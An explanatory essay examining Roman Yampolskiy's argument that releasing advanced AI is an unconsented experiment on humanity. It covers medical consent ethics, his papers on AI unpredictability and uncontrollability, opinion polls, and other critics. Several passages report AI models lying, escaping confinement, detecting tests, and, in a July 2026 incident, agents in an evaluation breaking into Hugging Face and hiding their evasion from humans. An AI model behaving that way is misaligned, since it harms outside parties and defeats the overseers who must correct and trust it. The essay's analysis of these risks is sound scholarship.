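# Roman Yampolskiy's argument that releasing advanced AI is an experiment on humanity without consent

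## Informed consent in research and Yampolskiy's early case for reviewing AI projects

Roman Yampolskiy argues that the companies building advanced AI are running an experiment on eight billion people who never agreed to take part. He adds that those people could not validly agree even if asked, because nobody understands the systems well enough to know what they would be agreeing to.

Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His 2008 doctorate dealt with security in online poker, where he wrote algorithms to detect bots playing against people. He realized that the bots would keep getting better, which led him to study how people could stay in charge of much more capable software. His university credits him with coining the term "AI safety" in 2011. In a July 2024 interview, UofL News' *Q&A*, he summed up his claim about consent by calling the arrival of superintelligence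 (a system that outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task) "an unethical experiment on all of us."

The vocabulary comes from the ethics of medical research, and the force of the claim depends on what that field demands of an experimenter.

### What researchers owe the people they study

American judges wrote the Nuremberg Code in August 1947, at the end of a trial of 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians, for murderous experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. According to *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997), a history of the Code, the defense lawyers pointed out that American scientists had also run dangerous malaria experiments on prisoners, so the court had to spell out when a risky experiment on a human being is permissible. It set out ten principles, the first of which is that the voluntary consent of the human subject is "absolutely essential."

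Shuster sorts the ten principles by who protects the subjects. Eight require researchers to do so, for instance by testing on animals first and by keeping the risk in proportion to the importance of the problem. The other two let subjects protect themselves by refusing to take part or by stopping partway through. By 1997 no country had adopted the whole Code as law, but a 1966 United Nations covenant had written the consent requirement into international law.

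In the United States, Congress set up a national commission in 1974 to work out the principles behind such rules. *The Belmont Report* (1979), which the Department of Health and Human Services still publishes, lists the three principles the commissioners chose. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and giving extra protection to those who cannot. Beneficence is an obligation to avoid harm and to weigh possible benefits against possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. The commissioners also cautioned that a procedure is not research merely because it is new or untested.

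Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a person who knows and understands what the researchers will do and what the risks are. *The Belmont Report* divides it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The Nuremberg judges had earlier required that subjects also be free to withdraw. For example, suppose a woman of thirty answers a clinic's advertisement for the first trial of a new drug in healthy volunteers.

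The doctor starts with disclosure. *The Nuremberg Code* requires the doctor to tell the volunteer the nature, duration, purpose and method of the experiment, the possible effects on her health, and "all inconveniences and hazards reasonably to be expected." So the doctor tells her that animals have taken the drug but no human has, that she will stay ten nights and give blood every few hours, and that some of the animals developed liver trouble at high doses.

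She also has to understand it. If she signs believing that the pill will cure her migraines, her signature is worth little, because the trial is meant to find what dose people can tolerate. A careful doctor asks her to explain the plan back in her own words.

A research subject's agreement must be voluntary, which excludes force, deceit and pressure. An employee asked to test her employer's drug may not feel free to refuse. Two prosecution witnesses at Nuremberg disagreed about whether prisoners could volunteer. The psychiatrist Werner Leibbrand held that they cannot, because a prisoner is in a forced situation. The physiologist Andrew Ivy thought that prisoners in a democracy could refuse without fear. Three decades later, the Belmont Report still described the question as a dilemma.

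Finally, she may go home on the fourth day, though she will still have the drug in her blood. Ivy similarly conceded under cross-examination that volunteers whom researchers had already infected with malaria could not fully withdraw.

Nobody yet knows what the drug will do in a human body, which is why the trial is needed, but her consent still counts. The judges asked that she be told of the hazards a researcher can reasonably expect, and the animal results, a small first dose and a doctor at the bedside put rough limits on those. Even with consent, the fifth principle forbids an experiment when there is prior reason to believe that it will kill or disable, except perhaps when physicians experiment on themselves.

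A review board must approve research on people before it starts, so the clinic submits its plan before recruiting anyone. Americans call this committee an institutional review board, and the British a research ethics committee. *Human participants in AI research* (2023), which gives guidelines for AI researchers, recommends that the board include scientists, community representatives and people who know research ethics, none of whom belongs to the research team or stands to profit from the result. The board, which the volunteer never meets, exists because she relies on the doctor to tell her what the trial involves, and the doctor wants the trial to happen.

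### The 2013 essay

Yampolskiy called for boards of this kind more than a decade before he talked about consent. His blog essay *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* (27 May 2013) begins with a worry about brilliant machines that lack common sense. In its example, someone orders a superintelligent machine to make all people happy, and the machine looks for the method that uses the fewest resources. A daily cocktail of drugs, forced lobotomies, or surgery to fix a smile on every face would each satisfy the order.

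Yampolskiy then discusses research that societies already restrict. Human cloning, certain medical and psychological experiments on people, and experiments on great apes face bans or legal limits because they may hurt the test subjects. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons face moratoriums because they may devastate humanity. He puts some AI research in the second group. He accepts narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, such as sorting mail or checking spelling, but writes that research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) "should be considered unethical." By AGI he means a machine that can solve any kind of problem and improve its own design.

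He gives two grounds, human extinction and the welfare of the machine. He argues that a machine that keeps improving itself will eventually outperform people in every domain and make them unnecessary. People may lose to machines in direct competition, or they may voluntarily hand over power because the machines make fewer mistakes. On the second possibility, he quotes the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which describes a society so dependent on its machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. He also argues that an AGI might have humanlike consciousness and so could suffer, which would be another reason that experiments on it are wrong.

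Yampolskiy proposes AI research review boards modeled on the medical ones. A team of AI experts would read each proposal and decide whether it concerned a limited system or might lead to a full AGI. Projects that might lead to a full AGI would lose their funding or face a partial or complete ban. He makes an exception for work on safety measures and control mechanisms aimed specifically at AGI.

Most of this condenses earlier academic work. Yampolskiy presented *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011, and Springer published the proceedings in 2013. In the paper, he dismisses attempts to let machines make ethical decisions and challenges scientists to build systems that can prove their own safety. He and Joshua Fox, a research associate at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent machines, expanded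 the paper into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which the philosophy journal *Topoi* printed in 2013. They make the same proposal for review boards there, under the heading "Unconstrained AI Research is Unethical."

The joint paper is more careful than the essay. Yampolskiy and Fox supply a step that the essay skips between "unnecessary" and "extinct," which is competition for resources. People need matter and energy to live, a machine can use the same matter and energy for almost any goal, and a much more powerful machine would get them. They also call AGI research unethical only when it goes ahead "without careful safety design in advance," a condition that the essay leaves out. They think the risk of machine suffering depends on the design and is greatest for a machine modeled on the human mind, and they recommend building machines that do not feel pain. If engineers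 can do that, the second ground no longer applies.

Yampolskiy and Fox also cite two precedents. Review boards have overseen university research since the 1970s and have managed to regulate it despite limited enforcement powers. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety standards for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, and ruled out some experiments, such as cloning pathogens. Yampolskiy and Fox point out that scientists have largely kept to those rules, though breaking them might have given someone a competitive edge.

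Asilomar is a better match for Yampolskiy's proposal because a medical board judges what a study may do to the people enrolled in it, while an AGI board would have to judge what a line of research may do to everyone else. *ESR* (2021) reports that one university added a second panel for AI projects, the Ethics and Society Review, because ordinary boards evaluate harm to human subjects but not harm to society. Researchers there had to complete the review before receiving money from a major AI grant program, and 58% of those surveyed or interviewed felt that it had influenced the design of their project. That is decent evidence that a funding condition can get researchers to think about society, but weaker support for Yampolskiy's scheme, since the panel gave advice and his boards would issue bans. A condition on grants also has little influence on a company that pays for its own research.

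The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) lists Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal among many calls for AI review boards. It recommends a committee structured like the biosafety committees that oversee recombinant DNA work, with some features borrowed from the boards that review research on human subjects and on laboratory animals.

Yampolskiy's early case for reviewing AI projects does not rely on consent. The word does not appear in the 2013 essay or in the section on review boards that he wrote with Fox, and their comparisons would not have supported an argument from consent. Great apes cannot give consent, and people restrict experiments on them because of what the experiments do to the animals. In the essay, humanity is the population in danger, like a city threatened by a biological weapon, and the only experimental subject in the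 strict sense is the machine that might suffer. In Shuster's terms, the argument belongs with the eight principles about what researchers must do to prevent harm and does not use the two that give subjects a say.

A convincing demonstration of safety should satisfy someone who objects only to the danger, and a board of experts could accept that demonstration on everyone's behalf. An objection based on consent is harder to satisfy, because even a safe experiment would involve people who never agreed to it.

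### From provable safety to impossibility

In 2013 Yampolskiy still hoped that an AI's safety could be demonstrated. He and Fox set their field a "grand challenge" to develop a safety mechanism that would keep working after thousands of generations of self-improvement, with each generation producing a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. They admitted that this was not close. Errors multiply as systems grow more complex, and a single bug would invalidate the guarantee. They also cited Löb's theorem, which they summarize as showing that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that it is sound. An AI might therefore be unable to prove that it, or the successor it designs, is safe. They expected that confining an AI to an isolated computer would be a temporary measure at best, and they acknowledged that several writers thought the challenge could not be met. Even so,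 they wanted researchers to define the right goals for a superintelligence, find a way to preserve those goals, and then enjoy the benefits.

Yampolskiy has since joined the skeptics. In September 2026 he said on The Great Simplification, a podcast hosted by Nate Hagens, that it had taken him "almost a decade" to realize that he was not going to control such machines. He said he had worked through the tools that control would require, finding each one impossible, before he drew a general conclusion that he now regards as common sense. A decade after the Thessaloniki paper would be about 2021, which fits with *On Controllability of AI* (2020). The main evidence for the timing is his own memory years later, and the change seems to have been gradual.

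Yampolskiy now compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to run forever without a serious mistake, no matter what hackers did to it or how much it changed itself. His policy proposals have also become stricter. The review boards proposed in 2013 would have examined projects one at a time and let some AGI work continue under supervision. On the podcast, he asked for a permanent ban on general superintelligence that would still allow narrow tools for jobs like protein folding.

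The tools Yampolskiy gave up on include explaining what an advanced system does and predicting what it will do next. The title of his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, lists the failure of both. The doctor in the drug trial relies on the same two abilities, to a modest degree, when she tells a volunteer what to expect.

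## The argument since 2024: why he says valid consent is impossible

By 2024 Yampolskiy was arguing that people cannot validly consent to advanced AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the host proposes weighing AI's benefits against its dangers, as people already do with cars. Yampolskiy replies that this requires data, which nobody can get if AI is unpredictable, unexplainable and uncontrollable. Developers would have to perform "an experiment on 8 billion humans without their consent." Even people who wanted to agree could not give informed consent, he says, because "they don't understand those things."

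He gave a fuller version in 2025 on Steven Bartlett's podcast, The Diary of a CEO, arguing that people cannot agree to something they do not comprehend, so nobody could ever run this experiment ethically. In April 2026, on the interview show Triggernometry, he asked, "Do 8 billion people agree to this experiment?" He then asked whether they wanted machines to take over their jobs.

In September 2026 he compared AI with gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them. "Don't do that type of experiment," he told Nate Hagens on The Great Simplification. His reason was that people should not create things they cannot control, which is closer to his 2013 essay than to the argument from consent. He also complained that companies release models even after seeing them fail tests: "It's lying, cheating, trying to escape, and then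 we release it anyway."

Yampolskiy's argument from consent comes from these interviews, but its premises come from his 2024 book, *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (Yampolskiy, 2024). The book has a chapter on each of the failures in its title, but none of its thirteen chapter titles mentions consent or experiments. In the publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, he warns that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. Much of the material is older than the book. For example, Courthouse News quoted a passage calling AI a "high-risk, negative-reward situation," which he had published in nearly the same words in 2020.

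### The argument in steps

Put together from the interviews, the argument runs as follows.

1. Releasing advanced AI is an experiment on everyone.
2. An experiment on people is ethical only if they give informed consent.
3. People can give informed consent only to what they comprehend.
4. Nobody comprehends advanced AI, because it is unpredictable and unexplainable.
5. So nobody can give informed consent to its release, and the experiment can never be ethical.

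Whether a release counts as an experiment is a separate dispute. In the Fridman interview, Yampolskiy takes it for granted that experiments on people need informed consent. Speakers often leave their moral premises unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from Fridman's podcast. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument relied on at least one unstated premise, most often a value judgment.

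The bigger problem is that a research subject has to comprehend the procedure and its risks, while Yampolskiy's papers are about whether anyone can comprehend the machine. Patients have agreed to general anesthesia for more than a century, although no doctor could fully explain to them how it works. The argument therefore also has to show that if people can't understand the system, they can't understand its risks.

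He also treats two complaints as one. The first is that nobody asked the public, which a referendum, for instance, could remedy. He seems to invite that with his question on Triggernometry. The second is that nobody could validly agree, even in a unanimous vote after years of public debate, so the only remedy would be not to build the system. If the second complaint is right, the first hardly matters, because the public's answers would not have counted.

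His remark about failed tests supports only the first complaint. He named no reports, and his claim that every model fails every test is hard to believe. But if companies do publish alarming results and release the models anyway, then somebody has found a hazard and described it in words the public can read. That is a good reason to ask people before exposing them to it, and some evidence that they could understand the question.

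### Unpredictability and the chess engine

Suppose a decent club player plays a strong chess engine. He knows he will lose, but he cannot say what the engine will play on move twenty. If he could predict its move every time, he could play those moves himself and would be as good as the engine.

Yampolskiy uses the same example, and his formal argument has the same structure. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" foresee the specific actions of an intelligent system, even when they know its final goals. He then argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

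This works against perfect prediction and not against much else. Someone could foresee nine decisions out of ten, or foresee what kind of decision is coming, without matching the machine. The club player could also learn the engine's next move by running a second copy of it, which takes no talent for chess. (With a dangerous system that is less comforting, since running it is the thing people wanted to know about in advance.)

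Yampolskiy concedes most of this. He accepts that people can do better than chance, and that they can typically predict a system's overall behavior without knowing the steps in between. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, knew that it would try to win but not which move it would make on a given turn. He also cites a study of computer models of physical processes, in which the large-scale behavior was predictable even where there was no shortcut for working out the details.

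Knowing the engine's moves hardly matters for consent. The club player can sensibly bet ten dollars on the game because he knows what he could lose and roughly how likely he is to lose it. The rules of chess limit what the engine can do to him, but nobody has set such a limit outside a game. Yampolskiy adds that in most real cases people may not know a system's goal precisely, or may know only a vague one, such as making the world better. This ignorance of goals and outcomes is a much better reason to worry about consent than the proof is, but the proof doesn't establish it, because it assumes that the goals are known and shows only that the steps are not.

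His argument is also in some tension with his own forecast. Hagens reminded him on The Great Simplification that he puts the odds of AI eventually causing human extinction above 99%. Yampolskiy answered that the figure reflects the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence, and that it is then a matter of time before the machine does something with us. If he is right, a researcher could disclose the risk in one sentence: nobody will control this machine, and sooner or later it will probably kill you. Most adults can understand that and would refuse, so the obstacle to consent would not be a failure of comprehension. The Nuremberg judges' ban on experiments that researchers expect to kill would apply whether or not they consented.

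Yampolskiy could reply that he is sure only that people will lose control. The result might be extinction, torture, or a comfortable life in which people decide nothing, like animals in a zoo. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that squirrels plotting to kill humans would never think of the methods humans have, and that people are in the same position when they try to imagine what a superintelligence would do. I think this reply supports part of the premise. People would know that the possible outcomes include the worst things anyone can imagine, but the range is so wide that describing it would give them little help in weighing it.

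### Unexplainability and partial explanations

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and the network's weights, but nobody could use it. A short explanation that named only the one or two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have gone the other way without them.

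He backs this up with a result about data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision, so he treats explaining as a kind of lossless compression. No method can losslessly shorten every possible message. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so at least two of the eight would share an abbreviation.

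The counting is correct, but it shows only that some strings can't be compressed, not that a trained network's decisions are among them. There is reason to doubt that they are, since networks learn by picking up patterns, and patterns make data compressible. A rejected applicant also doesn't need an explanation of the whole model. A short explanation such as "We would have approved you if your debts had been $5,000 lower" can be entirely true.

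Yampolskiy separately argues for incomprehensibility, the thesis that people could not fully understand some accurate explanations even if given them. If a chess program gives up its queen and displays the forced checkmate that follows in twelve moves, a patient person can check it. A superintelligence's reasons might be too long or too hard for anyone to check. It might also give a believable lie tailored to the listener.

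Yampolskiy sees little hope in studying a network piece by piece. He told Hagens that a researcher may find one cell that responds to faces but learns little from it about the whole network, which keeps growing. He said nobody can guarantee what a system will do without knowing how it makes decisions.

Consent does not require a guarantee. Patients who accept an anesthetic have no guarantee, only a record of how earlier patients fared. No such record exists for a superintelligence, so people would have to rely on whatever researchers could learn from weaker systems.

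### Uncontrollability and the right to withdraw

Yampolskiy's case against control begins with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. In *On Controllability of AI*, he distinguishes four ways in which the car might be under control:

- **Explicit:** it brakes at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- **Implicit:** it pulls over at the first safe spot.
- **Aligned:** it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop.
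- **Delegated:** it waits for no order and stops at the gym, because it believes the passenger could use a workout.

He argues that explicit control fails because a machine can neither obey nor disobey the order "Disobey!" without contradiction. But a soldier who cannot carry out that order is not out of control. His point about delegation is stronger, because a machine that acts on its better knowledge may keep its passengers safe, but they are no longer in charge. The two arrangements in between trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither. Yampolskiy allows that a system with limited capability could balance the two, and that it might be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk.

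The thesis matters for consent because it bears on the subject's right to stop, not because it shows that people fail to comprehend anything. If nobody can switch a system off or get away from it, nobody can withdraw, however well they understood the plan at the start.

### Consenting to unknown risks

A volunteer in a drug trial can consent to effects that nobody can yet list, because her doctor tells her that they are unknown. If that counts as comprehension, people could also consent to an unpredictable AI once someone had told them that it is unpredictable.

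Yampolskiy's best answer is that a drug trial limits the harm from unknown effects. It enrolls a few dozen people, and if the drug turns out to be poisonous, the rest of humanity never takes it. A volunteer risks only her own health and life, and she can refuse further doses. A superintelligence would expose everyone at once, including people who had refused, and it might leave nobody alive to learn from the result. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that with an existential risk "you only get one chance," whereas the victim of an ordinary hack gets a new password and credit card.

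That difference is serious, but it changes the argument. The objection is now that the harm would be universal and irreversible, and people can understand both ideas. It also depends on a forecast. Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks manageable. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Someone who agrees with LeCun about recovery will think AI is more like the drug trial than Yampolskiy allows.

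Releasing advanced AI exposes everyone to the risk, and each person can consent only for themselves. If seven billion people understood the risk and accepted it, the remaining billion would still be in the experiment. This is a stronger reason to think valid consent is impossible than anything in the papers on unpredictability or unexplainability, because it would hold even if everyone understood the AI perfectly.

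### Which systems, and when the experiment begins

Most of the formal work concerns superintelligence. The unpredictability proof assumes a machine smarter than any person. The uncontrollability paper deals with what Yampolskiy considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he leaves the easier cases for later. He accepts that people can fully explain and control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Only the mortgage example applies directly to the kind of network companies already use.

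For present models, he relies on observation. Developers supply data and computing power and then study the resulting system, rather than writing it line by line. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that after six months of training, it can take two or three years to work out a model's basic capabilities. He also said that testing can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out, because a model may detect that it is being tested or change its behavior later.

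These are good reasons for caution, but a volunteer can accept unknown hazards of this sort. In the same interview, Yampolskiy said that the damage from a failure is proportionate to what the system can do. By his own account, then, a weaker model can do only limited harm, which makes his best answer to the drug trial much weaker. The claim that nobody could validly agree is most convincing for a superintelligence, which in September 2026 he still placed in the future. He told Hagens that the leading labs would probably reach it in 2027, then added that self-improvement might start around then and that he did not know how long it would take.

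If he is right about superintelligence, asking for consent at release would be too late. He described to Fridman a hypothetical nine-month training run in which the model becomes superintelligent after two months. The developers keep training it, and by the time they start testing, it is already dangerous. He also said on The Great Simplification that a system might escape during the tests meant to decide whether to deploy it.

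An incident in July 2026 gives this some support. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the test harmed an outside organization that had never agreed to be part of it. Yampolskiy told Hagens that thousands of agents had been working together for months to get around their constraints and break out of confinement, without reporting it to humans. The agents were not superintelligent, and the damage was nothing like what he fears.

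Yampolskiy told Fridman he would drop his objection to a training run if developers could write down beforehand exactly what the next model would be able to do and got all of it right, a standard no drug company could meet for a new pill.

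## Other critics who call AI an experiment on the public

On 6 November 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told an audience at the Technical University of Berlin that everyone alive is one of the "guinea pigs in an enormous experiment being run by a dozen people." Bengio teaches at the University of Montreal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. His wording resembles Yampolskiy's, but he was objecting to how AI is evaluated for safety. AI companies still do much of this evaluation themselves. According to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, he compared AI with aviation, construction and pharmaceuticals, where companies must demonstrate to independent evaluators that their products are safe.

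Airline passengers do not sign a consent form for a new model of aircraft, but rely on a regulator that does not profit from selling the aircraft. Bengio wants something similar for AI. He proposed a coalition of countries to steer the technology toward public benefit. In September he had told the news agency AFP that AI needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms, and The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) lists institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards among his remedies.

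He also thinks that engineers can make advanced AI safe, whereas Yampolskiy thinks a safe superintelligence is impossible. His nonprofit, LawZero, has a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars, with support from Canada and Germany. One of its projects is Scientist AI, a design meant to give verifiable answers without pursuing goals of its own.

Radar Digital compared the lecture with the preliminary prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. In it, the company acknowledged that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, that models might become too advanced for people to evaluate, and that its safety measures might not be enough. Investors who read this can decline to buy the shares, but other people have no comparable way to refuse the risk.

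The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the word "experiment" more loosely. According to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, a summary of a panel he sat on with Bengio, he compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and called it a massive historical experiment that "we" are conducting, with effects that may not show for decades or centuries. In Harari's version, humanity is the only experimenter, so nobody is in a position to ask for consent. He worries that the results will come too late to help the people who lived through it.

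### The October 2025 statement

The signatories of a 2025 statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, explicitly demand public permission for superintelligence. They want its development prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in." Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on 22 October, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

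Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, collected remarks from the signatories, who do not all stress the same condition. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, comes closest to Yampolskiy's complaint about consent: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Bengio called for systems that cannot harm people and for the public to have a much stronger say. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

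Russell's description covers only one of the statement's two conditions. If scientists agreed in 2035 that a superintelligence would be safe but most people still didn't want one, Russell's account would let developers go ahead. The statement would still forbid it, because its second condition lets the public veto even a safe machine.

The signatories set no threshold for strong public buy-in and no method for establishing it. They also did not settle whether Americans alone could give it for a machine that would affect everyone. Philosophers disagree about whether a majority can accept a risk on behalf of people who reject it.

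### What the polls show

Alongside the statement, the Future of Life Institute published an online poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or opposed it altogether. Only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible," and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development.

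Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's full report, shows that the 64% combines 30% who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with about 34% who would accept it once developers had shown it to be safe. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents favored international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies. Decisions by these bodies would be closer to the review boards Yampolskiy proposed in 2013 than to a referendum.

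The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the poll's findings when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." The 95% is everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including those who were unsure or content to leave development to normal business processes. The institute also treats the other 5% as the share who support the status quo, although respondents could separately choose development by private companies through normal business, which is a fair description of the status quo. The pollster classed 16% of adults as accepting either ordinary commercial development or the fastest possible development.

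Respondents read a description of superhuman AI before they answered. It mentioned enormous possible benefits and extreme risks, which seems fair, but it also said that many researchers expect expert-level AI to lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. That forecast is contested and could have made people more cautious. Not many respondents seem to have accepted it, though, since few thought the transition would be quick.

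The poll also bears on whether the public understands enough to consent. The pollster asked 16 questions about what current AI can do, and 24% of respondents got at least 12 right. Just under half correctly judged whether AI can deceive people. Better-informed respondents were more worried. For example, 79% of the high scorers called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the low scorers. Knowing what current AI can do is far from understanding a superintelligence, but the result counts against the view that the public objects only out of ignorance.

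Some answers were inconsistent. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so at least a few must have endorsed both. A volunteer in a drug trial who both accepted and refused the drug would not have given consent.

More recent American polls mostly agree about safeguards:

- The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* covers 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026. 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.
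- In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.
- In October, 64% of adults in a poll by AP-NORC, a research center, thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping it under human control.

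The first of these probably overstates the agreement a little, because people tend to agree with a statement when they aren't shown an opposing one.

Support for a ban depends much more on the question asked. Common Dreams reported that over two-thirds of US voters backed a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, but the proposal combined a pause until guardrails exist with a complete ban on superintelligence. A voter who wanted only the guardrails might well have said yes. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* was that Americans want to slow development, not stop it, and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) reports that a majority prefers measures for safe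 deployment to an outright ban.

None of this shows what the other 95% of humanity wants, but it does support the complaint that companies are going ahead on terms many people would refuse. Refusing also requires less understanding than consenting. A volunteer in a drug trial has to understand the plan for her consent to be valid, but she can refuse without reading the form. So even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can comprehend a superintelligence, his argument would undermine only a future public vote in favor, not the public's objections.

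### Taylor on experiments already underway

Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, focuses on systems that companies already use. Like Yampolskiy, she starts from the history of the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report in her essay *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She argues that technology companies constantly experiment on people without the institutional checks that came out of that history.

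Taylor gives several examples of what she calls large-scale testing. Organizations have tried out biometric and payment systems in refugee camps to explore uses for blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger. Families have received rent-free housing in return for being subjects in a permanent marketing experiment. Mobile providers in Africa have offered their customers to firms that wanted to test financial and biometric products. She connects these examples to the software industry's habit of "continual beta," in which a company releases an unfinished product and watches people use it.

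Taylor counts the families in the free housing as an example even though they had agreed to a bargain, so she can't think consent is the only thing missing. A refugee who needs a payment system to buy food is even less able to refuse, much like the prisoners whose freedom to volunteer was disputed by witnesses at Nuremberg.

She calls generative AI an extreme case. Her evidence includes students who cheat with ChatGPT and lawyers who file briefs citing nonexistent cases. She also worries that people will lose what the philosopher Regina Rini calls the epistemic backstop, a shared benchmark for what counts as real. The cheating and false citations are far smaller harms than extinction, but they are already happening. They also affect people who never chose to use the product, such as a judge who has to check whether a cited case exists.

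European regulators have set up "sandboxes" where smaller companies can test AI on real populations and report the benefits and harms. Taylor doubts this can work for generative AI, because developers are already building it into the basic layers of other software, and it is unclear where the sandbox ends.

Taylor wants regulators to widen the definition of experimentation to include digital testing and then hold the people who run the tests accountable. She objects that current rules leave individuals responsible for AI safety. By that reasoning, requiring users to tick a consent box before opening a chatbot could make matters worse by adding to their responsibilities.

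### Whether a release is an experiment

One obvious objection is that selling a product is not research. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on federally supported research with people, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." A company launches a chatbot to win customers. It may learn a great deal from them, as a restaurant does when it tries a new menu, but the launch isn't designed for that purpose.

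The claim about eight billion people is harder to reconcile with the definition of a human subject. Under the same rule, a human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information, either by dealing with them directly or from identifiable private records. Someone who never uses AI, and about whom no developer collects information, is a bystander rather than a subject, even if the release later harms them. The same is true of a person who lives next to a virus laboratory.

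Even a deliberate experiment can fall outside the Common Rule. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds to see whether their own posts would change. It was a systematic investigation, and the results appeared in a scientific journal in 2014. The journal's editors later expressed concern about consent but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule. Taylor's complaint fits this case well.

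The legal objection proves less than it seems to, because the Common Rule determines which projects need a review board and does not cover everything people owe each other. Suppose a doctor gives patients an untested drug purely for profit and keeps no records. He isn't doing research, because he isn't trying to learn anything, but his patients have more reason to complain than the subjects of a proper trial.

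Some engineering ethicists use a broader idea of an experiment. In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger argue that engineering is a social experiment because engineers work in partial ignorance, cannot be certain how a project will turn out, and learn from their products after people start using them. Martin and Schinzinger admit that this differs from a laboratory experiment, since there is usually no control group and new knowledge is rarely the main aim. They still think the public is owed something like informed consent. Where engineers cannot identify everyone affected, a group that represents people with similar interests and exposure to the risk could consent for them.

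Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, developed this idea into a test in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with it to assess its risks and benefits, regardless of the developer's motives. He gives sixteen conditions for trying out such a technology responsibly.

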